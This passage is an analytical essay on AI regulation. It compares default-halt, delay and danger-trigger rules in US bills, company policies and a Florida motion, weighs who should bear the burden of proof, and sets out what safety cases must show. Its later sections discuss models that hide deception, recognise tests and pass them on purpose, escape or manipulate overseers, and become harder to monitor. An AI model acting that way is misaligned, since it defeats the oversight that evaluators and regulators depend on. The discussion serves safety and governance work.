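In March 2026, Sanders had already introduced a bill that would forbid the construction of new data centers until Congress enacts legislation that protects the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Developers could keep training models in their existing data centers, and they could not lift the moratorium by showing that a model is safe.

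The Los Angeles Times considered the Sanders-Casar bill unlikely to pass in a Congress that has struggled to agree even on milder rules. Any of the three bills that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The next Congress will be more favourable to such restrictions after November's elections.

### Amodei's five principles

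Anthropic has described the government's power to block a model in three ways within six months. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for government power to stop or discourage the release of any model that carried "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". Its leaked draft bill limited that power to imminent risks and required a court's agreement. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the draft would also have overridden certain state AI laws. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft.

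In his November essay, Amodei proposed a broader power as one of five principles for legislation. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test and audit frontier models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could follow a clear procedure to stop its release, its training and its use inside the company, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This power reaches much further into development than the June version did. It is still a danger trigger, because the authorities could act only after finding the risk unacceptable, and inconclusive tests on the hospital model would not give them grounds to do so.

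Two of the other principles would produce information for that decision. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as at release. They would also have to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. If a company has to complete an assessment before it starts a training run, the law holds up the run only until the document is complete, whatever its findings. Mowshowitz supported the requirement but doubted that anyone could specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

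The waiting period of 60 to 90 days is a delay, but the passage describing it, which Häggström (2026) quotes in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, gives a qualified agency discretion to lengthen it substantially. The word "discretion" suggests that the agency could do so without first finding a danger. But the passage could mean either that the agency may lengthen the wait for every model or that it may hold back a particular model it has doubts about. Only the second power could turn the delay into a default-halt rule.

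Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants the companies to stop unilaterally, calculated how much delay the waiting periods would add. He assumed that six more generations of models lie between the start of full self-improvement and the point of no return, and that nothing advances during each wait. On those assumptions, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would add 84 days in total, and the proposed law would add 360 to 540. The law's delay is still fixed, and it would end regardless of what the models turn out to be like. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, also called the proposed waits too short, Common Dreams reported.

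Amodei's last principle, which he calls pacing the frontier, is the one most likely to contain a true default-halt rule, but accounts of it differ on this point. Parekh and Common Dreams described thresholds that a company must meet before going further, so stopping is the default, as in Gupta's account. Mynavi News, however, described a power for the authorities to halt training or deployment when a model falls short. Under that version, the company could continue until an official acted, and an agency that was short of staff or unwilling to confront a large company would not stop it.

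His earlier writing favours the stricter reading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He suggested checkpoints as one mechanism. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a model that reached a defined level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go into use. This rule halts by default, but it fits with his view that pausing AI development altogether is "infeasible and undesirable", because a checkpoint would stop one developer at a time, and only until that evidence was provided.

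Amodei's proposal is not a bill. He calls it an early outline and has promised to make advocating for it one of his top priorities. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a law and AI institute, agreed with much of the essay but doubted the promise. He told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying, and said the only federal bill it had supported was the draft with the narrow blocking power.

### The Florida motion

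Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to impose a default-halt rule on OpenAI. He had sued the company and Altman in June 2026, after the state reviewed the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. On 28 September he requested a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing any AI models without guardrails and approval from an independent third party, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). His other requests concerned children's access to ChatGPT and the way it keeps users talking.

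Uthmeier's motion draws much of its argument from the industry's own warnings. It cites OpenAI's security incidents and treats public calls by Altman and others for government action as a request to "tie them to the mast". OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. The company and the state therefore favored similar halts that September, but OpenAI meant to judge its own safeguards, while Florida wanted an outsider to decide when the halt ended.

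If a judge granted the request as written, the order would be stricter in one way than anything in the Sanders-Casar approval system, because it would cover any AI model. A small program for sorting email would need the same third-party approval as a frontier system. The reported request does not identify the third party or give a standard for approval, so OpenAI would not know what it had to show.

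Under the motion, OpenAI may develop what it likes by default, because Florida has to persuade the judge before any restriction applies. Tom's Hardware noted that the consumer protection law behind the request provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", and it doubted that an order could govern model development elsewhere. If it could not, OpenAI could obey the order by doing the work outside Florida.

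OpenAI had earlier moved the lawsuit to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back, and it is now in state court in Highlands County. The judge there had not ruled on the injunction when FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* covered the filing in late September.

### The rules compared

The table assumes that the evidence about a model is inconclusive. "Status" is as of December 2026 unless the entry gives an earlier date.

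| Rule | Status | Step gated | Who must show what | Who decides | If nobody decides | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy before version 3.0 | Replaced February 2026 | Training and release near or above a threshold | Anthropic: model is below it, or safeguards suffice | Anthropic's executives | Stricter safeguards or a pause | Default halt above the threshold |
| Anthropic's policy since version 3.0 | In force, voluntary | None firmly | Anthropic: publishes roadmaps and risk reports | Anthropic | Work continues | Danger trigger at most |
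| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary experiment | Using a new frontier model to improve its successors | Nobody | Nobody | Use begins on day 15 | Delay |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | In force, voluntary | Frontier reinforcement learning runs | OpenAI's teams: the run is safe enough | OpenAI's executives | Run stops | Default halt |
| OpenAI's proposed industry standards | Proposal | Each capability threshold | Developers: safeguards are adequate | Nobody named | Development stops, with no enforcement | Default halt in principle |
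| Google DeepMind's framework | Version of September 2025, voluntary | Release, and some internal use, above critical levels | Google DeepMind: an adequate safety case | Its own governance body | No release | Default halt, but not for training |
| EU Code of Practice | In force for signatories | Development, marketing and use | Developer: risks are acceptable | Developer, with later checks by the Commission | Developer may not proceed | Default halt that the company judges |
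| California's SB 53 | In force | None | Developer: publishes a framework and follows it | Attorney general, after a violation | Work continues | Disclosure rule |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced September 2025 | Commercial deployment | Developer: it has cooperated with testing | Department of Energy | Release allowed after cooperation | Default halt for non-cooperation only |
| Sanders-Casar: superintelligence | Unveiled September 2026 | Development and deployment | Nobody can lift it | Congress | Ban continues | Prohibition |
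| Sanders-Casar: pause | Same bill | Advanced AI development | Government: agency and rules are in place | Federal government | Pause continues | Halt that developers cannot lift |
| Sanders-Casar: approval | Same bill | Deployment, perhaps also training | Developer: meets the agency's rules | New federal agency | No deployment | Default halt |
| Sanders's data center bill | Introduced March 2026 | Construction of new data centers | Nobody; Congress must legislate | Congress | Moratorium continues | Halt that developers cannot lift |
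| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision when last reported | Deployment | Government: risk is foreseeable and imminent | Federal court | Work continues | Danger trigger |
| Amodei: testing and auditing | Outline | Release, training and internal use | Authorities: risk is unacceptable | Government agency | Work continues | Danger trigger |
| Amodei: waiting period | Outline | Using a new frontier model to improve its successors | Nobody, unless the agency can hold back a single model | Government agency may extend | Use begins after 60 to 90 days | Delay |
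| Amodei: pacing the frontier | Outline | Training and deployment above a threshold | Developer: safety matches capability | Government agency | Accounts differ | Probably default halt |
| Florida motion | Pending in late September 2026 | Development of any OpenAI model | OpenAI: enough to win outside approval | Unnamed third party | OpenAI stops, if the judge grants the order | Default halt, not yet ordered |

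## Why the burden should or should not move to developers

Several of the American proposals would let a developer continue with a model whose tests were inconclusive. Advocates of default-halt rules think this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. But the burden has several parts, and some of the reasons for moving it to developers justify moving only one part.

### The parts of the burden

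The burden includes producing evidence about a model, paying for that evidence, persuading the reviewer, and losing if the reviewer remains unsure. In an ordinary lawsuit, all of this usually falls on the person who sues, but a law on AI can divide it among different parties.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, divides the burden. Companies training frontier models would have to write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Developers would therefore produce much of the evidence. But if a cabinet secretary restricted a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the company could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan,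 *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). Inconclusive evidence would count in the company's favour. The company would presumably have to obey while it waited, since the hearing comes after the order, and each violation could cost it up to $10 million a day.

Anthropic's draft bill divides the burden differently. According to Stanciuc, a developer could pay the outside evaluators who check its models, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. But the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court, so the public would bear the risk of inconclusive evidence.

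A rule can also place the burden of proof on the developer while someone else does the testing. For example, a government laboratory could test every new frontier model at public expense, with development halted until the results satisfy a reviewer. If the results were unclear, the project would stay halted, even though the developer had neither run nor paid for the tests. A legislature might prefer this because a public laboratory has less reason to leave out an unfavorable result, or because a small company could not afford the tests.

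By definition, a default-halt rule moves only the risk of inconclusive evidence to developers. The other parts of the burden tend to follow, because a company that cannot proceed until a reviewer is satisfied has a strong reason to gather evidence and argue its case. But a law can make a developer run and pay for every test and publish the results, and still let it continue whenever the results are unclear.

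Lawmakers must also decide who pays if the decision to continue is wrong. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei's outline would add the new safety rules to existing tort law, which lets injured people sue, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. A company with official permission to continue would then still have a reason to worry about the model's safety. But a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts.

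### The argument for reversal

In 2023 Akash Wasil, a co-author of both papers on affirmative safety, objected in an online debate that people who test AI models seemed to treat a model as safe whenever they failed to find anything dangerous. He wanted companies to be required to produce evidence of safety, which a government or government-approved body would review. He compared this to American drug regulation, in which the manufacturer runs the trials and cannot sell the drug until the regulator has approved it. He thought such a system was worth pursuing for AI, but did not claim that a government was likely to adopt it.

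The argument for moving the burden to developers rests on four premises. Developers know more than anyone else about their systems. They create the risk and profit from it. Some of the possible harms cannot be undone. And wrongly stopping a safe model does less harm than wrongly continuing with a dangerous one.

If developers know most, it may follow only that they should produce the evidence. If they also profit most, perhaps they should pay for it. Neither premise establishes whether development should halt when the evidence is inconclusive, so the case for a default halt depends mainly on the other two premises.

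### Who knows most

AI companies have more staff, money and access to their own models than outside auditors do. They also know how they trained a model, which may matter more as models improve. An outsider checking whether a model deceives its testers has to catch it doing so, and the model may be good at hiding it. The developer may be able to argue instead that nothing in the training would have rewarded deception. Making or checking that argument requires detailed knowledge of the training.

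Outsiders can close some of this gap if the law gives them access, as Amodei's outline would. Anthropic has already begun working with outside evaluators inside the company. The better this works, the weaker the case for relying on the developer's own account, although an evaluator who arrives after a training run still has to reconstruct what happened during it.

A more serious objection is that nobody may know whether a model is safe, including its developer. Miotti and Wasil wrote in 2023 that people regularly discovered new abilities in AI systems long after developers had released those systems to millions of users. If a developer does not know what its model can do, requiring it to show that the model is safe will not reveal whether it is.

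Supporters of a default halt can accept this and still want one. Wasil and colleagues treat poor understanding of a system as a source of risk in itself, and quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Hot gas had damaged seals in shuttle boosters on earlier flights. Feynman argued that the success of those flights did not guarantee the success of the next one unless engineers completely understood the damage. By the same reasoning, a year without disaster from a model that nobody understands is weak evidence that its more capable successor will be safe.

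So the objection weakens the first premise but does little to support the other side. If developers know a great deal, they should tell the reviewer. If nobody does, the answer depends on what should happen when nobody knows, which the knowledge premise doesn't address.

### Who gains and who is harmed

A company that builds a dangerous model takes most of the profit if things go well but suffers only part of the damage if they go badly. Suppose that halting would cost a company $1 billion, and that the most it can lose in a catastrophe is its entire value of $1 trillion. If it cares only about money, it will continue as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. But if the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage to everyone, and the $1 billion were the only cost of halting, society should want the company to stop at any chance above 1 in 100,000. The company would therefore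 accept a risk up to 100 times as large as society should.

The premise is weakest in assuming that only the developer loses from a halt. Customers would lose a better product, and patients might wait longer for a treatment. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* cites scientific discovery, new businesses, medical treatments and defence against cyberattacks as benefits that AI is already bringing. If a halt cost society $50 billion instead of $1 billion, society's limit would rise to 1 in 2,000, and the company's limit of 1 in 1,000 would be only twice as high.

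The gap between a developer's interests and everyone else's depends on how much of the benefit of its models reaches other people, so a default-halt rule might correct a large distortion or a small one. It could also overcorrect, because a reviewer can be as one-sided as a company. An official who approves a model that causes a disaster will probably lose their job, while the people who would have benefited from a blocked model may never find out.

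Where the burden should lie also depends on whether the people exposed to the risk have agreed to it. Miotti and Wasil cite a 2023 poll in which 82% of Americans preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, which ran the poll, favours regulating AI, and respondents in 2023 could not have known much about the benefits they might be giving up. Still, the poll is some evidence that the public would not happily take the risk for its share of the gains.

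### Harms that cannot be undone

Most regulation relies on learning from mistakes. For example, a car maker recalls a model after its faulty brakes hurt people. Miotti and Wasil argue that this approach cannot work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. For that kind of harm, if a rule requires evidence of danger before regulators can act, the evidence might come too late.

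The same reasoning does not extend to every AI harm. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's draft bill would count a risk as serious enough to block a model if it involved more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Any deaths would be permanent, but the country could investigate the event and change the law. Wasil and colleagues' list of risks includes increased discrimination in hiring, which courts and regulators could correct afterwards. A default halt for these harms needs some justification other than the claim that society would never recover.

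Delay can do permanent harm too. If a halt postpones a cancer drug by a year, the drug comes too late for the people who die that year. Amodei names the benefits of AI as one reason not to stop. Another is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and one that gained a decisive military advantage might never give it up.

Supporters of a halt can reply that however many people die because of the delay, society can still notice its mistake and lift the halt, whereas extinction would leave no one to correct anything. This reply works well against the objection about the cancer drug but less well against the one about the authoritarian state, since a government with permanent control over everyone else would also remove the chance to correct the mistake. Deciding between these dangers requires estimating how likely each is.

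### Comparing the two mistakes

The usual way to compare them is to multiply each loss by its probability. Let *p* be the chance that the next step in development causes a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, and *H* the cost of halting, measured in the same unit as *L*. Then a developer should

**continue only if *p* × *L* < *H***

The two sides are equal when *p* is *H* divided by *L*. Above that chance, the developer should halt.

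These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a billion people, and halting for a year would lead to 100,000 deaths by delaying medical advances by a year. The break-even chance of catastrophe is then 100,000 divided by a billion, or 1 in 10,000. A pessimist might put the chance at 1 in 1,000, which is above break-even, and an optimist might put it at 1 in 100,000, which is below it.

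| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths from continuing | Deaths from a year's halt | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (pessimist) | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | Halt |
| 1 in 100,000 (optimist) | 10,000 | 100,000 | Continue |

Much of the dispute about where the burden of proof belongs is a dispute about *p*. The pessimist and the optimist agree about how bad a catastrophe would be, how much a halt would cost and how to weigh the two, but they want opposite rules because the pessimist's estimate of *p* is above the break-even chance and the optimist's is below it. Better tests could bring their estimates together, as the second test did in the earlier worked example, but until then each relies on their initial estimate.

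If a legislator doesn't know which of them to believe and gives each an even chance of being right, her own estimate is the average of the two, or about 1 in 2,000, and she should halt development. She should halt it whenever she thinks there is more than 1 chance in 11 that the pessimist is right. The loss from a catastrophe is so large that even a small chance of a high risk can justify halting, so uncertainty about the risk tends to favour it.

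But the same reasoning applies to the harm from a halt. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a year's halt would lead to 10 million deaths, perhaps because better AI would have stopped a pandemic. The expected number of deaths from halting rises from 100,000 to 1.09 million. Now even the pessimist, who expects a million deaths from continuing, should narrowly prefer to continue. Anyone who claims that a wrongful halt does less harm than a wrongful continuation has to count the rare halts that would do great harm.

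A regulator who sets a ceiling on risk also implicitly estimates these quantities. With the numbers above, the 1 in 100,000 limit that Wasil and colleagues gave as an example for loss of control is ten times stricter than the formula requires. The two would match if the loss from a catastrophe were ten billion lives, somewhat more than everyone now alive. People who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent put the loss far higher. Almost any chance of catastrophe then justifies a halt, so the formula would stop nearly all models and be of little help in choosing between them.

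### Risk that depends on what people do

Amodei runs a company that builds frontier models, but Wasil and colleagues report that in 2023 he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI as a whole at between 10% and 25%. If the lower end were spread evenly over 20 generations of frontier models, each would carry a chance of about 1 in 190. With the losses assumed above, continuing with the next generation would cause more than 5 million expected deaths, against 100,000 from a year's halt.

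In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei rejects the idea that developing AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the chance depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and on whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. On this view, developers can stop, continue as they are, or continue with better safeguards.

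His objection applies to the simple formula, but a small change can account for it. Let *q* be the chance of catastrophe that remains after a halt, since the developer may resume work later or someone else may go ahead. A developer should then continue only if (*p* − *q*) × *L* < *H*, where *p* − *q* is the risk that the halt removes.

The change makes short halts look better. If a year's halt results in 100,000 deaths, a six-week halt results in about 11,500. For the pessimist, who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000, a six-week delay is worthwhile if it cuts that risk by a little over 1%. Anthropic said that it would use its six-week delay to improve the security and alignment of its next model, and a 1% cut seems a modest goal for that work. But a developer under a default-halt rule cannot know how long the halt will last, so it may result in many more deaths than a six-week delay would.

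The same change can also justify continuing. If most of the danger comes from competitors who would not stop, *q* is nearly as large as *p*, and a halt by one company removes little risk but still has all the drawbacks of halting. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called stopping the creation of superintelligence "unintuitively risky and difficult", because more and more groups could afford to build it. They thought that stopping everyone would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Their argument is a reason to doubt that a halt would remove the risk, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

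### When precaution forbids itself

Some advocates of reversal appeal to the precautionary principle instead of estimating these numbers. Under the mild form that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty does not excuse governments from taking cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. A default-halt rule applies a stronger version to one step in AI development.

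The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option. A government that blocks a nuclear power station because nobody has proved it safe may end up with a coal plant, which nobody has proved safe either. People think the principle gives them an answer because they notice one danger and overlook the other. A regulator could ask an AI developer to prove that a training run will not cause a catastrophe, and the developer could ask the regulator to prove that a halt will not cause deaths or help a hostile state, but neither could provide that proof.

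Sunstein's objection refutes any argument that goes directly from uncertainty to a halt, but it does not refute every rule that halts development by default, since a legislature might have compared the risks of halting with those of continuing before choosing the default. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for potential catastrophes, provided that governments also consider the downsides of their precautions. An advocate who relies on such a principle has to say which catastrophe the halt would prevent and what its downsides might be.

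A related complaint is that society would have lost a great deal of useful technology if it had always required inventors to prove safety first. One answer is that critics of a new technology should first have to show that it could plausibly cause a disaster, and only then should its makers have to show that a particular product will not. Under this approach, most inventors would never have to prove safety.

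Supporters of reversal think critics of AI have already given enough evidence of danger to shift the burden to developers. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so those companies cannot easily argue that the danger is imaginary. But the signatures do not show how large the danger is. A 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction might deserve global attention without justifying a halt to every training run.

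In the 2023 debate, some participants agreed with Wasil that developers should carry the burden but questioned his comparison with drug regulation. They thought the American drug regulator had sometimes kept useful medicines from patients, and preferred aviation as a model. Another participant replied that few people complain about excessive caution in aviation because it mostly costs money, while delaying a medicine can lead to deaths. He pointed out that the United States had approved its first Covid-19 vaccine later than Britain. If the benefits of AI are mainly convenience and profit, aviation is the better comparison and a mistaken halt would do little harm. If AI does speed up medicine as much as its developers hope, halting its development involves the same difficult trade-off as drug approval.

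### Whether the careful developer should go first

Another participant in the debate agreed that the burden belonged on developers but worried that strict rules might stop a responsible company from being the first to deploy human-level AI and let a less responsible one do it instead. If the rule covers every company, though, a careful developer should find it easier than a reckless one to show that its AI is safe, because it has better evidence. The danger comes from developers the rule does not cover, such as those in other countries.

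Suppose the careful company's model carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe. A rival that no rule binds has an even chance of building its own model, which would carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, so the rival also adds a risk of 1 in 2,000. At first sight the careful company might as well continue, since its model adds no more risk than the rival does.

But the rival may carry on as before even if the careful company goes first. Continuing then leaves the world with both companies' risks, or about 1 in 1,000 in total, while halting leaves only the rival's 1 in 2,000. On the earlier figures of a billion deaths from a catastrophe and 100,000 from a year's halt, continuing adds 500,000 expected deaths and avoids only 100,000, so the careful company should halt. Continuing is better only if it reduces the rival's risk by at least four fifths.

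Amodei thinks a careful leader can reduce the risk that others create. In his "Race to the Top" theory, other companies copy a leader's safety practices, partly because they compete for the same staff, and well-built AI systems may be among the best defences against badly built ones. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A leader that shared its safety methods might well lower a rival's risk, but the rival might also rush to catch up and take less care.

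Who a rule covers matters as much as how strict it is. The shared standards that OpenAI proposed in November would bind the companies that adopted them, so none of those companies would fall behind another by being careful, but the standards would not restrain a company that refused. A default halt on only one developer has to be justified by the risk of that developer's own models, while a halt on the whole field can also remove the risk from its rivals' models.

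## What a safety case for further training must contain

A default-halt rule requires each developer it covers to write a safety case that a reviewer can accept or reject. Engineers developed such cases mostly for machines whose behaviour they could calculate or test in advance, but a developer seeking to continue AI training must make its case about a model that the training has not yet produced.

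### The parts of the argument

A safety case begins with a top claim, for example that continuing a reinforcement learning run until 1 March will not cause serious harm outside the company. If the claim were simply that the model is safe, nobody could say how much evidence would be enough.

The safety case must then describe the setting in which its claim holds. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers do this by drawing a boundary between the parts they control and the system's environment, and listing the conditions in which the system will operate. If the boundary is too small, they overlook some risks they are responsible for, and if it is too large, they have to answer for risks they cannot control. For a training run, a boundary around the model alone would leave out the graders, the computing cluster and the staff who respond to alerts.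 A boundary around the whole internet would make the developer vouch for the security of every website.

Sub-claims break the top claim into parts that someone can check. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests doing this in stages. The developer first describes all the AI systems, other software and people involved, and how it wants to use them. It lists the outcomes that must not happen, such as the model's parameters leaving the company's servers. It defends its assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the parameters. It then divides the whole into small subsystems, such as one AI agent and the program that checks its output, and argues that no subsystem could cause a listed outcome by itself. Finally, it argues that the subsystems could not cause one together. This last stage is needed because the individually harmless actions of a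 thousand agents could add up to an attack.

Every chain of sub-claims should end in evidence, such as test results, training records or an analysis of earlier runs. Clymer and colleagues follow British practice and draw the argument as a chart, with claims in boxes and lines running down to the evidence. A reviewer can follow any line to a test and ask whether the test supports the claim above it. A missing step is much easier to notice in the chart than in a long list of good test results.

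The case must also address the objections that would defeat it, which engineers call defeaters. A defeater can make the argument fail even if all the evidence is accurate. For example, a model may have behaved well in every test, but only because it recognised them as tests. A good author lists the defeaters they can think of and explains why each does not apply, or what staff will do if it does. Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers also read a "risk case", which makes the argument against the system. They also recommend that auditors keep checking after approval, and withdraw the approval if new evidence invalidates the case.

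Long, a doctoral student who works with safety engineers at the University of York, doubts that these methods transfer easily to highly capable AI. He argues that applying them soon raises unsolved scientific problems that researchers study in agent foundations, the basic theory of systems that pursue goals. One difference is that an AI model, unlike a reactor, can move itself outside the operating conditions its designers chose. If it gets onto the internet, every sub-claim that assumed isolation fails at once.

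### Four ways to argue that a model will not do harm

Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer might use into four kinds, which they called inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. They expected developers to rely on them roughly in that order as models became more powerful.

A developer making an inability argument claims that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server. A red team (people acting as attackers) works out how the model or its users might cause the harm, then designs simpler tasks that any model capable of carrying out those plans should be able to do. Engineers train the model on these tasks, and the argument holds only if the model still fails them. Without this training, a model might fail because it was holding back or because its instructions were poor. Clymer and colleagues preferred training on worked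 examples by humans. Reinforcement learning gives weaker evidence of inability because a model that never succeeds by chance has nothing to learn from.

Users often build software around a model that makes it much more effective, and Clymer and colleagues thought that a red team was unlikely to find the best such software. The developer therefore has to argue that its red team is nearly as good as the attackers, or that staff would notice improvements in time to reassess.

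An inability argument also assumes that the model will remain incapable as people modify it. A developer might be able to show this for a finished model over a few months. But a training run is meant to make a model more capable, so the argument can cover a run only up to some limit.

Since 2024, developers have also had to stop arguing that their models are incapable of some harms. Anthropic had to do so for biological weapons with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI for cyberattacks with GPT-6 Astra. A developer needs a different argument for those harms, but it can still argue that its model is incapable of others.

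In a control argument, developers claim that measures outside a capable model would stop it from causing harm. They need evidence that the measures work against the model's best attempts to get round them. OpenAI's control argument became weaker in October 2026, when outside evaluators reported flaws in the company's internal systems (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026).

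In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would not cause the harm even though it could. The developer has to test the model in a wide variety of circumstances, show that it consistently behaves in some desirable way, such as following the developer's rules, and argue that it will keep doing so in conditions the tests did not cover.

Tests are poor at ruling out rare failures. Suppose that one task in 10 million leads a model to try something destructive. A developer who tests it on a million tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing this happen. In a training run with 200 million task attempts, it would happen about 20 times.

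Deliberate deception is even harder to rule out, since a model waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave would pass the tests on purpose. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways to respond, both of which they expected to require fundamental research advances. The developer could show that the model is probably not faking, perhaps by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Or the developer could try to find out whether the model internally represents its actions as harmful, whatever it tells people.

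Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments, and the one based on a model's written reasoning was among the three best for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems. That argument now looks less dependable. InfoCom reported in December that OpenAI has found its models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. OpenAI explained in November that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. If stronger models do this less often, reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence that a strong model is safe than that a weak one is.

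Developers cannot assume that each model will be at least as trustworthy as the last, since GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's alignment tests.

A deference argument relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers that the model is safe, much as a regulator relies on expert witnesses. The developer has to show that the advisers' judgements are at least as reliable as those of human decision-makers, and that the advisers consistently give their best judgement. Showing the second requires a separate trustworthiness argument, so anything that makes AI models less trustworthy in general also makes the advisers less credible. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to need deference arguments last, once AI systems had become too complex for people to assess.

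OpenAI already depends on its models for parts of this work. It wrote in August that automated investigators examine suspicious activity for its monitoring system, and that it expected models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If a safety case reports that monitoring found nothing serious, and AI models did most of the examining, that claim is partly a deference argument, and the reviewer should ask what reason there is to trust those models. A weaker model may be easier to trust, but it is more likely to miss what a stronger model is doing.

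### Arguing about a model that does not exist yet

Clymer and colleagues wrote about decisions to deploy a model, and noted that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. The adaptation is difficult because a developer can test a model before deploying it, but before a training run it can test only the model that it will start from. Reactor designers also write their safety case before construction, but they can calculate how steel and water behave at a given temperature, whereas nobody can calculate what a neural network will learn from 200 million attempts at programming tasks.

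*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls for a safety case at every checkpoint of a government-led project and a board with legal authority to reject the training of new models. But its reasons for early checks also make it doubtful that anyone could write a watertight case before training begins. A sufficiently powerful model might escape or manipulate its overseers before its training is complete. New abilities surprise even a model's developers, who don't fully understand how performance depends on computing power, and progress may come in sudden jumps. If so, a case written before training could reliably cover only the beginning of the run.

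Developers can partly avoid the problem by forecasting from smaller runs, as OpenAI did in August before starting its largest run. Suppose that a developer trains three models with 1, 2 and 4 units of computation, and that they deceive their users in 0.4%, 0.6% and 0.9% of test tasks. Each doubling of computation multiplies the rate by 1.5. A run with 32 units is three doublings from 4 units, so the forecast is about 3%. The developer can then argue in its safety case that the other safeguards are strong enough for a model that deceives people that often.

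Extending a trend works less well for an ability that appears suddenly. Suppose that all three models score zero on a test of breaking into protected computers. These scores show no trend, so the developer can't use them to predict whether the model trained with 32 units will also score zero or will acquire the last skill it needs and succeed half the time. The developer could make the test more informative by scoring each step of a break-in separately, since a model that can do nine steps out of ten is much closer to success than one that can do two.

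A forecast also needs a measure of capability that means the same thing for small and large models. OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, misses some gains in capability, and the company's chief scientist acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time, but outsiders cannot verify the values because the company calculated them with internal code.

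Checkpoints reduce how far ahead a developer has to forecast. The developer stops the run at intervals, tests the partly trained model and writes a new safety case for the next stage. Some of the evidence then comes from the model itself, and the developer can compare the last forecast with what happened. A badly wrong forecast is a reason to doubt the next one, even if the model turned out to be safer than expected.

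The further apart the checkpoints are, the more developers must predict in each safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in 2025 that OpenAI's policy required new evaluations each time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic's required them at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as extra computation. If it increased a hundredfold, OpenAI would run six rounds of evaluation, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. The companies meant these schedules for testing capabilities, but the same arithmetic would apply to safety cases. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends reports at regular dates and whenever a model shows one of a list of specified abilities.

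Checkpoints that are closer together take more time and computing power, and staff who write a safety case every week might start copying the previous one. Even with close checkpoints, the model may become dangerous and do damage between tests.

The developer can deal with that gap by limiting the run, for instance by capping its computation or stopping it at a certain score on a capability test. The case then only has to show that the run will stop in time, so the developer need not predict what unlimited training would produce. The limit has to leave a margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can succeed on 60% of a set of break-in tasks. If earlier runs gained at most 7 percentage points between checkpoints, and testers might underestimate a model's ability by up to 10 points, training should stop when the measured score reaches 43%.

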